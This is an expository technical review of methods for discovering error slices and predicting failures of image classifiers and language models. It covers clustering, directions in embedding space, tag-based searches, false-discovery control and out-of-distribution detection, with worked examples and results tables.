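A useful slice is both error-prone and coherent, meaning that its examples share something a person could name. The 100 X-ray films with the highest loss are error-prone, but they may be a mixture of blurred images, wrong labels and rare diseases. Clustering films by appearance gives coherent groups, but the model may do well on all of them. Researchers search for such slices in held-out data because a large network fits its training examples so closely that few errors remain there.

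### Clusters that share a mistake

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, looks for groups of images that have similar embeddings and also similar labels and predictions. It computes the embeddings with CLIP and fits a mixture model, in which each slice $S_j$ has its own average embedding and spread, its own mix of labels $y$ and its own mix of predictions $\hat y$. The fit maximises

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^\gamma\, P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^\gamma.$$

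With $\gamma = 0$, this is ordinary clustering of the embeddings $z_i$. With a very large $\gamma$, the embeddings have little effect on the slices, which become groups such as "all missed pneumothoraces".

Suppose two equally large slices contain only films showing a pneumothorax, and the model detects 95% of them in one slice and 30% in the other. If a missed film's embedding fits both slices equally well, its chance of belonging to the slice with the 30% detection rate is 50% when $\gamma = 0$ and 0.70/(0.70 + 0.05), or 93%, when $\gamma = 1$.

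Domino names a slice by first subtracting the average embedding of the slice's most common class from the slice's average embedding. It then picks the phrase whose CLIP embedding best matches the difference.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a known slice. They made some slices rare, added label noise to some, and linked the label to a misleading attribute in others. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On natural images, it ranked the slice's correct name first among thousands of phrases in 35–41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

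The choice of embedding mattered greatly. The main measure was precision-at-10, the share of a discovered slice's ten highest-ranked examples that belong to the true slice. For trained models on natural images, CLIP embeddings scored nearly 15 points higher than those from the classifier's own last layer. The gap was much smaller for misleading attributes, probably because a model that relies on an attribute has to encode it.

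For those slices on natural images, sorting the examples by label and prediction worked better than Domino. If a classifier relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax, most of the cases it misses will have no drain, so the missed cases already nearly match the true slice.

### A movable region of high loss

A mixture model has to sort the whole dataset. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, look only for the worst region. They place a ball with centre $\mu$ in the classifier's last-layer space and give each example the weight

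$$k_i = \max\bigl(1 - \tau \lVert z_i - \mu \rVert^2,\ 0\bigr),$$

which is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at a distance of $1/\sqrt{\tau}$. They then move and resize the ball to maximise the weighted average loss, on the condition that the weights add up to at least $S$. Without this minimum size, the best ball would contain only the single example with the highest loss. They set $S$ to 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data. To find a second region, they reduce the losses of the examples already covered and search again.

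On a model that guesses the perceived gender of faces, the first five regions contained

- faces in profile,
- young children,
- shadowed or partly hidden faces,
- Black faces in poor light,
- Asian faces.

For a sentiment classifier trained on English, the first region contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative. By contrast, almost all of the individual reviews with the highest loss had wrong labels, such as a four-star rating for a CD that the reviewer called a waste of money. Isolated wrong labels have little influence on the search because a region needs many neighbouring errors.

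The results on chest X-rays were less convincing. Two regions contained films with a letter "R" at the side and films with very high contrast, but both kinds were also easy to spot among the films with the highest loss. d'Eon and colleagues lacked the radiological expertise to interpret the other regions. They warn that a search can reveal a systematic error but can't prove that a model has none.

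### A direction that separates right from wrong

A failure can also correspond to a direction in the space. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, take the held-out examples of one class and train a linear support vector machine on their CLIP embeddings. This is a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary, in this case the examples that the model got right and those it got wrong. Its score for an example, the decision value, is

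$$s(z) = w \cdot z + b.$$

Very negative values mark the examples that most resemble the model's mistakes. The separator's accuracy on additional held-out data shows how consistent those mistakes are, since a flat boundary can't separate errors from correct predictions if the errors have nothing in common.

The direction $w$ also helps describe the failure. The method embeds a general caption, such as "a photo of a cat", and more specific ones, such as "a photo of a white cat on grass". It subtracts the general caption's embedding from each specific caption's embedding, rescales the difference to length 1 and computes its decision value. The specific caption with the most negative value describes the failure.

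To test this, Jain and colleagues removed most of one subclass from each of the 20 broad classes in CIFAR-100, for example beavers from aquatic mammals. The reduced subclass had the most negative caption in 80% of the broad classes and was among the top two in 95%. Each broad class had only five captions to choose from, so guessing would score 20% and 40%. The result is still strong, but the task is much easier than choosing among thousands of phrases.

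The separator can also select new training images from a pool of extra labelled images. One computes each image's decision value with the separator for its class and adds the $K$ images per class with the most negative values. On CIFAR-100, this improved accuracy on the reduced subclasses more than adding random images or those with the lowest confidence, with about the same overall accuracy. This is probably because low confidence also selects images that are hard for unrelated reasons, whereas the separator can only use a pattern that many errors share. If there is no such pool, the captions can serve as prompts for an image generator. Retraining the last layer with 100 generated images per class improved accuracy on real images that matched the captions.

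Jain and colleagues also examined a classifier that detects fluid around the lungs. It raised a false alarm on 12.6% of films without fluid. In 38% of the films without fluid, the X-ray beam had passed from front to back, a view doctors use when a patient is too ill to stand. This view accounted for 55% of the false alarms, so the false-alarm rate was about 18% on front-to-back films and 9% on the rest. The separator flagged 28% of films without fluid, and 60% of the flagged films had this view. The separator therefore found a real pattern, but the classifier had got at least 55% of the flagged films right. The separator also finds only one direction per class, so it can miss a second, less common failure.

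### Compactness on a neighbour graph

A coherent group can have a long or curved shape that doesn't fit in a ball. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, therefore measure coherence on a graph. They link each example to its $k$ nearest neighbours in CLIP space, with $q_{ij} = 1$ if $j$ is one of the neighbours of $i$ and 0 otherwise. The compactness of a slice is

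$$\text{MC}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i, j \in S} q_{ij},$$

the average number of an example's nearest neighbours that are also in the slice.

Their algorithm, MCSD, gives every example a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and maximises loss and compactness together:

$$\sum_i w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j q_{ij}, \qquad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $\alpha$ limits the slice to a share of the $n$ examples. Suppose a slice can hold three films, with $k = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$. Three scattered films, each with a loss of 3, score 9 in total. Three films that are one another's nearest neighbours, each with a loss of 2, score $6 + 6 = 12$, so the algorithm selects them over the scattered films.

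On 886 of the public test cases that Eyuboglu and colleagues had created, precision-at-10 was as follows:

| Method | Misleading attribute | Rare subclass | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

MCSD's slices were also the most compact, as expected of a method that maximises compactness. The precision scores are better evidence because they are based on the known slices.

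On CheXpert's chest X-rays of healthy patients, accuracy was 63% in the slice MCSD found and 91% overall. All the X-rays that Yu and colleagues sampled from that slice were side views. MCSD needs only a loss for each example, so it also works for tasks other than classification. For a model that locates pedestrians in street scenes, it found a slice of images taken at night.

### Neighbours with nothing in common

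All of these methods assume that errors with a shared property lie close together in the representation space. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with CelebA portraits, which have 40 recorded attributes such as hair colour and glasses. In CLIP space, the average distance was 9.49 between two random portraits and 8.89 between portraits that shared at least five attributes. Portraits with five shared attributes were still farther apart than a random pair 34% of the time, compared with 50% if the attributes made no difference. The paper concludes that a cluster will inevitably include images without the property behind the failure, so its description will be poor.

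This objection is stronger against methods that use plain distances than against methods that use directions. Suppose two kinds of film have 100-dimensional vectors with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their averages are 4 units apart along one direction. Two films of the same kind are then farther apart than two films of different kinds about 35% of the time, because the other 99 directions dominate the distance. But a flat boundary halfway between the averages classifies 98% of the films correctly, so a linear separator could find such a group even though distances barely reveal it.

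Yu and colleagues' second reply is that neighbour graphs capture shared properties better than overall spread does. In CelebA, the variance of the embeddings was larger for blond men (39.6) than for all blond people (36.2), although blond men have more in common. Compactness, the graph-based measure, was higher for the narrower group in every such comparison. This supports using the graph, but the comparisons cover only a few broad attributes and don't guarantee that a discovered slice has a short description.

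### Starting from descriptions

Rezaei and colleagues avoid the problem by reversing the order. A tagging model first lists what each image shows, and the search then looks for combinations of tags on which the classifier does badly. A combination counts as a failure if it covers enough images, if accuracy on them is far below the class average, and if removing any one tag gives a clearly easier group. One example is the combination of black, hanging and branch in images of apes. The classifier was 86% accurate on apes overall but 42% accurate when all three tags were present. On new images, it was 55–56% accurate with any two of the tags and 69–73% accurate with any one.

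The approach can find only what the tagger describes. A tag such as "white" may refer to the background instead of the animal, and a general tagger is poorly suited to X-rays.

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses GPT to propose attributes suited to the task. These cover the main object, the background and the whole image, and some come from asking how pairs of images differ. The method then tags every image and tests combinations of tags. Adding a tag never increases the number of matching images, so once a combination matches fewer than ten, the search can skip every combination that extends it. For combinations of four attributes, the full algorithm was about 510 times faster than brute force.

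HiBug2 found 1,086 error slices for a ResNet18 that distinguishes five kinds of bear. Adding 500 images from the worst slices to the training data raised accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% for 500 random images.

Combinations of tags can't easily express relations such as "a bicycle partly hidden by a person" or "a dumpster that looks like a truck". *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore has a language model write whole hypotheses, drawing on both general knowledge and captions of the data. A vision-language model then scores how well each image region fits each hypothesis. The method keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as the score rises.

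Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, argue that such descriptions may not reflect why the classifier failed, because they come from a separate model. CB-SLICE instead uses concept bottleneck models, which first predict nameable concepts and then compute the class from those predictions alone. It finds the concepts whose values most affect the output and clusters the wrong predictions by the model's scores for these concepts.

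In one test, a model had to add two handwritten digits. CB-SLICE found a group of errors in which the model misread the right-hand 3 as a 2 and so answered 5 instead of 6. In another group, the model recognised every concept correctly but still got the sum wrong, because that combination of concepts was rare in training. The two failures need different remedies. The method requires concept labels, however, and doesn't work on an ordinary network.

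### What the scores measure

If $O_j$ contains the ten highest-ranked examples of discovered slice $j$, and there are $m$ true slices $S_1, \dots, S_m$, precision-at-10 is

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \frac{|O_j \cap S_i|}{10}.$$

Konforti and colleagues compared five methods on concept bottleneck models, including GEORGE, the clustering method that supplies groups for robust training. MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs, both indoors and outdoors. The last column is for the digit task.

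| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

CB-SLICE has an advantage here because it clusters only the wrong predictions and uses concept labels that include attributes defining the true slices, such as the background in Waterbirds.

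Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark for object detection. Three experts defined 21 kinds of failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these and to a similar set for segmentation. GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. Of GH-ESD's 102 candidate hypotheses, 74% matched a true slice, and together they covered 90% of the true slices. Of HiBug2's 3,666 candidate combinations, 36% matched a true slice, and together they covered 71%. However, the same language model wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses and judged the matches, which may have favoured GH-ESD.

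Scores from different papers aren't comparable. Zhang and colleagues report 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues report 0.53 on an ordinary network. One likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set, where waterbirds on land are very rare.

The measure also ignores everything after the tenth example, and taking the maximum over slices favours methods that return many of them. If a true slice makes up 5% of the data, ten random images score 0.05 on average, but with 1,000 random slices there is a 64% chance that at least one scores 0.4 or more. Konforti and colleagues therefore also measure the share of the whole matched slice that belongs to the true slice. On Waterbirds, this share was 0.70 for CB-SLICE and 0.17 for Domino.

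### From a slice to a correct hypothesis

A developer still has to work out what the images in a slice have in common and whether that property explains the errors. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues studied how people do this and found that a description can fit most images in a slice even though the model does not underperform on all images that fit it. Different people also formed different hypotheses from the same slice.

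The first problem is that an algorithm searching for errors can leave out similar examples that the model gets right. Suppose a test set has 1,000 side views and the model is wrong on 60 of them, no more often than on other films. The search might return a slice with 40 of these 60 films. Someone who saw only that slice would conclude that the model fails on side views, although it is 94% accurate on them. The clinical cluster of men with a high body mass index may have the same problem.

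Johnson and colleagues therefore advise against judging an algorithm by how many images in a slice match a common description. They suggest using disagreement between people to generate further hypotheses.

*What could go wrong?* (Csurka, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) evaluates descriptions with a separate measure for each of the two questions. The first is the share of images in a cluster that a sentence fits. The second is the share of sentences that identify a real failure, meaning that average performance on all images that fit the sentence is below the overall average by a set margin. The description "a side view" would do well on the first measure but fail the second.

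Interactive tools can make this check part of the search. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) lets users of an object detector describe a suspected failure in words. It then finds matching detections and computes the detector's precision and recall on them, so users can drop a wrong hypothesis before collecting data for it.

### Slices that appear by chance

A search that tries thousands of candidate slices is more likely to flag some by chance. Suppose a model is 78% accurate on every kind of image, and a search flags any slice on which accuracy is more than 20 points lower. A slice of ten images is flagged if the model gets at most five right, which has a probability of 4.8%. Among 10,000 such slices, the search would wrongly flag about 480. With 50 images per slice, the expected number falls to about four.

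This matters for HiBug2, which accepts slices with as few as ten images and uses the same 20-point margin. Chen and colleagues report that the worst tenth of slices overlapped by 86% on average between four object detectors. That doesn't rule out chance, because all four detectors processed the same images, and a few hard images can lower the scores of the same small slices for every detector. The accuracy gained by adding images from the worst slices is better evidence because it was measured on a separate test set.

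Testing on new data, as with the clinical clusters, removes most chance findings. Only about 23 of the 480 false slices would fall below the threshold again. Real failures should mostly persist. Accuracy for the black apes, for example, was 41.9% on the images used in the search and 41.2% on new ones. The accuracy drop is usually somewhat smaller on new data. In one search of the same dataset, Rezaei and colleagues accepted only drops of at least 30 points, and the average drop for three-tag failures was 26.8 points on new images.

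With many candidates left, the second test also needs a correction. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\, q.$$

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts $m$ candidate slices by p-value, smallest first, and gives the $k$-th slice a limit of $kq/m$. It finds the last slice whose p-value is within its limit and accepts that slice and all those before it, which keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below $q$ if the tests are independent. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30 and $q = 0.05$, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure accepts three slices. A Bonferroni correction would accept only the first.

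Zhang and colleagues tried this correction with a version of GH-ESD that tests the rank correlation between a hypothesis's score and the errors, and the results remained stable. Their default version is more likely to find a trend that is due to chance, because it keeps the steepest trend from many windows that can contain as few as five image regions.

New data cannot confirm that a classifier does poorly on a slice if the rule that defines the slice uses the classifier's predictions. A mixture model can assign a new chest X-ray to a slice by its embedding alone, or by its embedding, label and prediction together. Suppose the slice consists of missed pneumothoraces, and the rule selects X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" that the classifier predicts are "normal". The classifier will then be wrong on every new X-ray in the slice, whatever the images look like. A fair test requires selecting the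 X-rays by their embeddings or by a description before looking at the predictions.

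## How far density and geometry predict failure

A hospital has to label X-rays before it can search them for clusters of errors, but it could compute density and distance for each X-ray as it arrives, without new labels. It is less clear whether these measures would predict the classifier's mistakes. In the materials experiments, errors were higher on average in sparse regions, but many individual points did not fit this pattern.

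Distance from the training data can help a hospital predict which films a classifier will get wrong, but mislead it about which of two classifiers will do worse on its patients. Suppose model A is 90% accurate on films near its training data and 70% accurate on distant ones, while model B is 98% and 85% accurate. Distance is a useful warning for both models, since each is less accurate on distant films. But if 20% of the hospital's films are distant for model A and 60% are distant for model B, overall accuracy is 86% for A and about 90% for B, so B is more accurate despite having more distant films.

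### Distant radar images that models classify correctly

Something similar happened in a study of radar images. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained 50 copies of a small network to distinguish ten kinds of vehicle, using simulated images with heavy noise added. They called a new image an outlier if it lay farther from its nearest neighbour among the noisy simulated images than 99% of those images lay from theirs. The table gives the range over four of the models, chosen to include weak and strong ones:

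| Test images | Outliers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, noisy | 1.3–1.6% | 93.7–96.1% |
| Simulated, no noise | 48.3–92.0% | 91.0–99.1% |
| Real, familiar angle | 15.8–32.1% | 69.0–87.2% |
| Real, steeper angle | 81.6–95.6% | 26.3–80.7% |

Removing the noise moved many images away from the training vectors but barely reduced accuracy. About 60% of the noise-free images are clean versions of training images, so they should be easy. Still, anyone who ranked the test sets by their share of outliers would have expected lower accuracy on these images than on real ones at a familiar angle, when it was actually higher.

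The share of outliers also poorly predicted which model would be most accurate. At the steeper angle, the model with the most outliers was the most accurate, although this test set has only 114 images. Across all 50 models, the share of images that were not outliers correlated significantly with accuracy on only one of the four test sets, where the correlation was 0.36 and explained about 13% of the variance.

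Rainey and colleagues conclude that detecting outliers is not a substitute for measuring performance. That is right for comparing datasets or models, but in their results outlier status did help predict errors on individual images. On real images at the familiar angle, all four models were less accurate on outliers, by 10 to 24 percentage points. The best model got 78% of the outliers right, compared with 92% of the other images. A person who checked every outlier would have reviewed 32% of the images and caught about 56% of that model's errors.

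Distance may not be the best predictor of failure. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared many confidence scores on models trained on four image datasets. Simple scores based on the output probabilities best identified misclassified images. With convolutional networks, scores based on geometry became more competitive as the new data grew less like the training data.

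### Domain feature collapse

Feature collapse can place an input the model can't handle close to the training vectors. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that collapse is inevitable when all the training images come from one domain, such as chest X-rays.

They divide an image $x$ into class features $x_y$, which distinguish the classes, and domain features $x_d$, which identify the kind of image. Every training image is an X-ray, so recognising an X-ray doesn't help the model distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. They then assume that training minimises the information bottleneck loss

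$$I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y).$$

The mutual information $I(a; b)$ measures how much knowing $a$ reveals about $b$. The loss therefore penalises everything the vector $z$ retains about the image and rewards what it retains about the label $y$. If domain and class features are independent, then

$$I(x; z) \ge I(x_d; z) + I(x_y; z).$$

Information about the domain increases the penalty but not the reward, so the best representation that still determines the label has $I(x_d; z) = 0$. Yang, Kar and colleagues suggest that a model with this representation might classify Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because it ignores the colour.

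The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Ordinary training minimises the classification loss, which doesn't explicitly penalise extra information, and real networks need not compress fully. Domain and class features may also be related, for example if a hospital uses one scanner for its sickest patients. If the domain features are constant in the training data, $I(x_d; z)$ computed on that data is zero for every representation, including one that would react strongly to a cartoon, so the theorem doesn't determine what the network does with images from other domains.

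For partial compression, Yang, Kar and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which relates errors to information. Suppose half of all images come from the training domain, and a detector that sees only their vectors wrongly judges a share $e$ of them. The vectors must then contain at least

$$1 + e \log_2 e + (1 - e) \log_2 (1 - e)$$

bits about the domain. This is 0.71 bits for an error rate of 5% and 0.12 bits for 30%. But it is only a minimum, and a poor detector may waste information that the vectors contain. Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge this and did not measure the mutual information itself.

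Their experiments used 11 single-domain datasets, including tissue samples, satellite images and playing cards. They set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of familiar images, then counted how many unfamiliar images it accepted. The table gives averages for ten of the datasets, with a ResNet-50 as the classifier. DINOv2 is the general image model, which they used without further training.

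| Detector | Unseen classes, same domain | Images from other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Nearest neighbours, classifier's vectors | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance, classifier's vectors | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbours, DINOv2 vectors | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 filter, then classifier's nearest neighbours | 64.3% | 2.5% |

If the classifiers' vectors contained no information about the domain, any detector based on them would also accept about 95% of the images from other domains. Mahalanobis distance accepted only 16.2%, so the collapse was far from complete. The choice of score therefore explains much of the failure. DINOv2 rejected almost all images from other domains but was worse at detecting unseen classes from the same domain. Combining the two representations avoided most of the weakness of each.

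In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) make the milder claim that training on one domain concentrates the variation in the few directions that separate the classes and leaves differences between domains small. They measure this with the effective rank, which is 4 if four directions have equal variance and the rest have none. On six of eight datasets, the effective rank was close to the number of classes, although the vectors had 2,048 coordinates.

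Images from other domains usually still stood out in directions other than the class directions, but a small difference there barely changes ordinary distances. If two images differ by 10 units in the class directions and a new domain adds 1 unit in another direction, the Euclidean distance increases only from 10 to 10.05. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this in principle, but in practice people add a constant to the variances to keep the calculation stable, which limits the correction.

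Detectors must also fail for reasons other than collapse. In the 2025 experiments, a classifier trained on photographs of rocks kept an effective rank about 62 times the number of classes, yet nearest-neighbour distance wrongly accepted 62% of images from other domains. With a classifier trained on colon tissue, where the collapse was severe, it accepted 13%. The rock photographs vary widely and include oddities such as a marble countertop, so a threshold that accepts 95% of them has to be loose.

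### Directions the classifier ignores

*Don't forget the nullspace!* (Idnani, Madan and colleagues, 2023) linked failures on new domains to directions that don't affect the learned features. If a layer multiplies its input $z$ by a matrix $W$, its null space contains every vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$. Adding such a vector to the input doesn't change the output, since $W(z + v) = Wz$. For example, a layer that computes only $3z_1$ gives 6 for both $(2, 0)$ and $(2, 50)$. If the classes in a new domain differ mainly in $z_2$, later layers can't tell them apart.

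Idnani and colleagues found data from new domains in such directions for networks trained on five image collections, including rotated digits and wildlife photographs. Projecting the networks' internal vectors onto the directions that gave the highest training accuracy consistently improved results on new domains.

Directions in activation space that a classifier's output layer ignores can help detect unfamiliar images. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) splits a classifier's activations into the components that affect its output most and least. The least influential components separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than the raw activations did. But an image that is unusual only in the ignored directions will get the same prediction as an ordinary image, and that prediction may well be right.

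A model can also be wrong on inputs that lie where its training data was dense. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, point out that two domains can have identically distributed vectors with the classes swapped. Normal films from a new hospital might lie where abnormal films lay in training, and vice versa. No measure of density could detect this without labels.

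### Looking at image frequencies instead

Halimi and colleagues grouped chest X-rays by how their energy is spread over coarse and fine detail, without using the classifier's representation. They trained classifiers for three findings on CheXpert and tested them on three other collections. X-rays with unusual frequency profiles formed groups of fewer than ten, which the researchers merged into a single outlier group.

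Across the nine combinations of finding and collection, AUROC averaged 0.086 lower in the outlier group than on the whole test set. The average drop was 0.025 for films flagged by Mahalanobis distance and 0.032 for films flagged by another established detector. For fluid around the lungs in one collection, the outlier group's AUROC was 0.645, compared with 0.835 overall and between 0.82 and 0.87 for every group defined by age, sex or view.

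Performance was worse on the outlier group in seven of the nine combinations but slightly better in the other two. The groups are probably small, and the reported AUROC values have no margins of error. On CheXpert's own test films, the classifier did about as well on the outlier group as on the others, perhaps because it had learned to handle that range of frequencies. An unusual frequency profile is therefore a reason to check a film, but it doesn't always mean the classifier will do badly.

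### OODSelect and the reversed trend

An average over new data can also hide failures. Models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually also have higher accuracy on shifted data, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found large parts of standard test sets where this trend reverses (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*).

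Their method, OODSelect, starts with hundreds or thousands of models and a record of which shifted examples each one classifies correctly. For a chosen subset size $S$, it gives each example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and minimises

$$\text{corr}\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\, \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{s}\bigr) + \lambda \Bigl(S - \sum_j s_j\Bigr)^2.$$

Here $\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}$ lists the models' accuracies on familiar data, and $\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{s}$ lists their accuracies on the selected examples. The first term favours examples on which the better models do worse, and the second keeps the subset close to the chosen size. The table gives the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

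| Task and shifted data | Shifted examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments, other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects, new photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife, new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
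| Objects, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Accuracy on familiar data had a correlation of 0.85 with accuracy on all the chest X-rays, but −0.83 with accuracy on a selected subset of 50,000. Both can be true if accuracy on the remaining X-rays rises steeply with accuracy on familiar data. For example, if each extra point of accuracy on familiar data came with a 0.2-point drop on 70% of the X-rays and a 2-point rise on the other 30%, average accuracy on the X-rays would rise by $0.3 \times 2 - 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.46$ points.

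Selecting examples by distance in CLIP space consistently missed the reversals that OODSelect found. Salaudeen and colleagues chose the shifted examples farthest from the familiar ones in this space, where neighbours often have little in common, and the correlations often stayed positive.

### What selecting examples afterwards can show

Like a search for error slices, OODSelect can find a pattern in pure noise. Suppose there are 1,080 models, and whether a model gets an example right has nothing to do with its accuracy on familiar data. By chance, about half of the examples will still correlate negatively with that accuracy, at about −0.02 on average. If errors on different examples are independent, accuracy on a subset of 1,000 such examples will have a correlation of about −0.6 with accuracy on familiar data, but this correlation would disappear on new models.

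Salaudeen and colleagues therefore selected the examples using 60% of the models, tuned the method on another 20% and calculated the final correlations on the remaining 20%. The reversed trend remained even when the final models had different architectures from those used for selection, though its strength changed. This is good evidence that the better models actually perform worse on these examples.

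However, they did not hold out any examples. The method requires knowing which models classified an example correctly, so it can't determine whether a new patient's film belongs to the subset. A negative correlation also gives only the direction of the trend. Accuracy on the subset might fall from 90% to 60% as models improve on familiar data, or only from 90% to 88%.

The cause is also uncertain. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the pattern to spurious correlations, but wrong test labels could produce it too, because a better model disagrees with wrong labels more often. As a check, they selected the examples that models misclassified most often and found a correlation near zero. But when nearly every model gets an example wrong, the results vary too little to show much correlation. Among the 7,500 hardest chest X-rays, where results varied more, the correlation was −0.44.

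Normal films made up 39% of the selected subset, compared with 38% overall. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the better models just classify more films as normal, because the subset would then consist mostly of abnormal films.

Salaudeen and colleagues describe the subsets as coherent. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random ones did, which shows that the search is consistent, but the examples may not share an identifiable property. In the chest X-rays, one category of pleural conditions was somewhat more common in the subset (68%) than overall (61%). For photographs, a language model's descriptions of the subsets were unreliable.

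### Compressed classes and transfer to new tasks

Geometry may be more useful for comparing models. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, a paper for ICLR 2026, tested whether the shape of each class in representation space predicts how well a model's features will work on new classes. They treat the vectors of a class as a cloud, or manifold, and ask how many random dimensions one needs to keep the clouds separable by a flat boundary at least half the time. For $P$ classes, this number is

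$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P \cdot D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,(1 + R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})}.$$

The effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud varies, and $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the cloud's spread relative to its centre. The utility $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$, between 0 and 1, is low when the network has compressed the clouds more than separating them requires. All three give more weight to the points that matter most for the boundary. With two classes, $R_{\text{eff}} = 1$ and $\Psi_{\text{eff}} = 0.9$, reducing $D_{\text{eff}}$ from 10 to 8 lowers $N_{\text{crit}}$ from 11.1 to 8.9. Lower-dimensional clouds are therefore easier to separate, which helps on the original task.

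For new classes, the relation was reversed. Chou and colleagues trained networks of five architectures on CIFAR-10, varying the optimiser, learning rate and weight penalty. All the networks fitted more than 99% of the training images and had a test accuracy between 88% and 95%. The researchers then froze each feature extractor and trained a new output layer on classes from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Networks with a lower effective dimension and utility on CIFAR-10 did worse on the new classes, and both measures were much better predictors than CIFAR-10 accuracy. One possible reason is that strong compression discards features that are needed to distinguish the new classes but not the original ones.

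They also applied the measures to 20 architectures pretrained on ImageNet, each with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights always had higher ImageNet accuracy. For 14 architectures, the same set of weights scored better on both measures, and that set did better in 92 of 126 tests on new datasets (73%). Choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time across all 20 architectures.

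The older weights usually transferred better, so always choosing them would have been right in 85 of the 126 tests. Choosing by the measures was right in only seven more, all from the one architecture for which they favoured the newer weights. Eight of the 14 architectures also belong to a single family, RegNet, so the comparisons are far from independent. The controlled experiments on CIFAR-10 are stronger evidence.

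The result also doesn't extend to every kind of shift. When Chou and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on noisy or otherwise corrupted images of the same ten classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. Using a hospital's classifier unchanged on films from a new scanner is closer to this case than to training a new output layer for new diseases.

Geometry may also help in choosing a warning score for a given model. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight measures of neural collapse to recommend a shortlist of scores for each network. They fitted the method on one architecture and tested it on another. Picking the best score from each shortlist, instead of always using the strongest single score, reduced the average shortfall from the best available score by 55–80%. This overstates the practical benefit, because a user without labelled new data wouldn't know which score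 on the shortlist was best.

### Extra features in language models

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, presented at ICML 2026, measured how unusual a prompt is inside a language model by counting the features it activates. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal vector $x$ as a combination of a few features from a long list. It computes

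$$z = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz$$

and learns to minimise $\lVert x - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$. Here $z$ holds the strengths of the features. The first term keeps the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ accurate, and the second keeps most of the strengths at zero.

To control what counts as unusual, they trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple children's stories that were almost certainly free of typos. They then added one typo to each of a growing share of the words. The number of different features the stories activated rose almost linearly with that share. With a typo in every word, the stories activated nearly 30% more features in the model's sixth layer than they did without typos.

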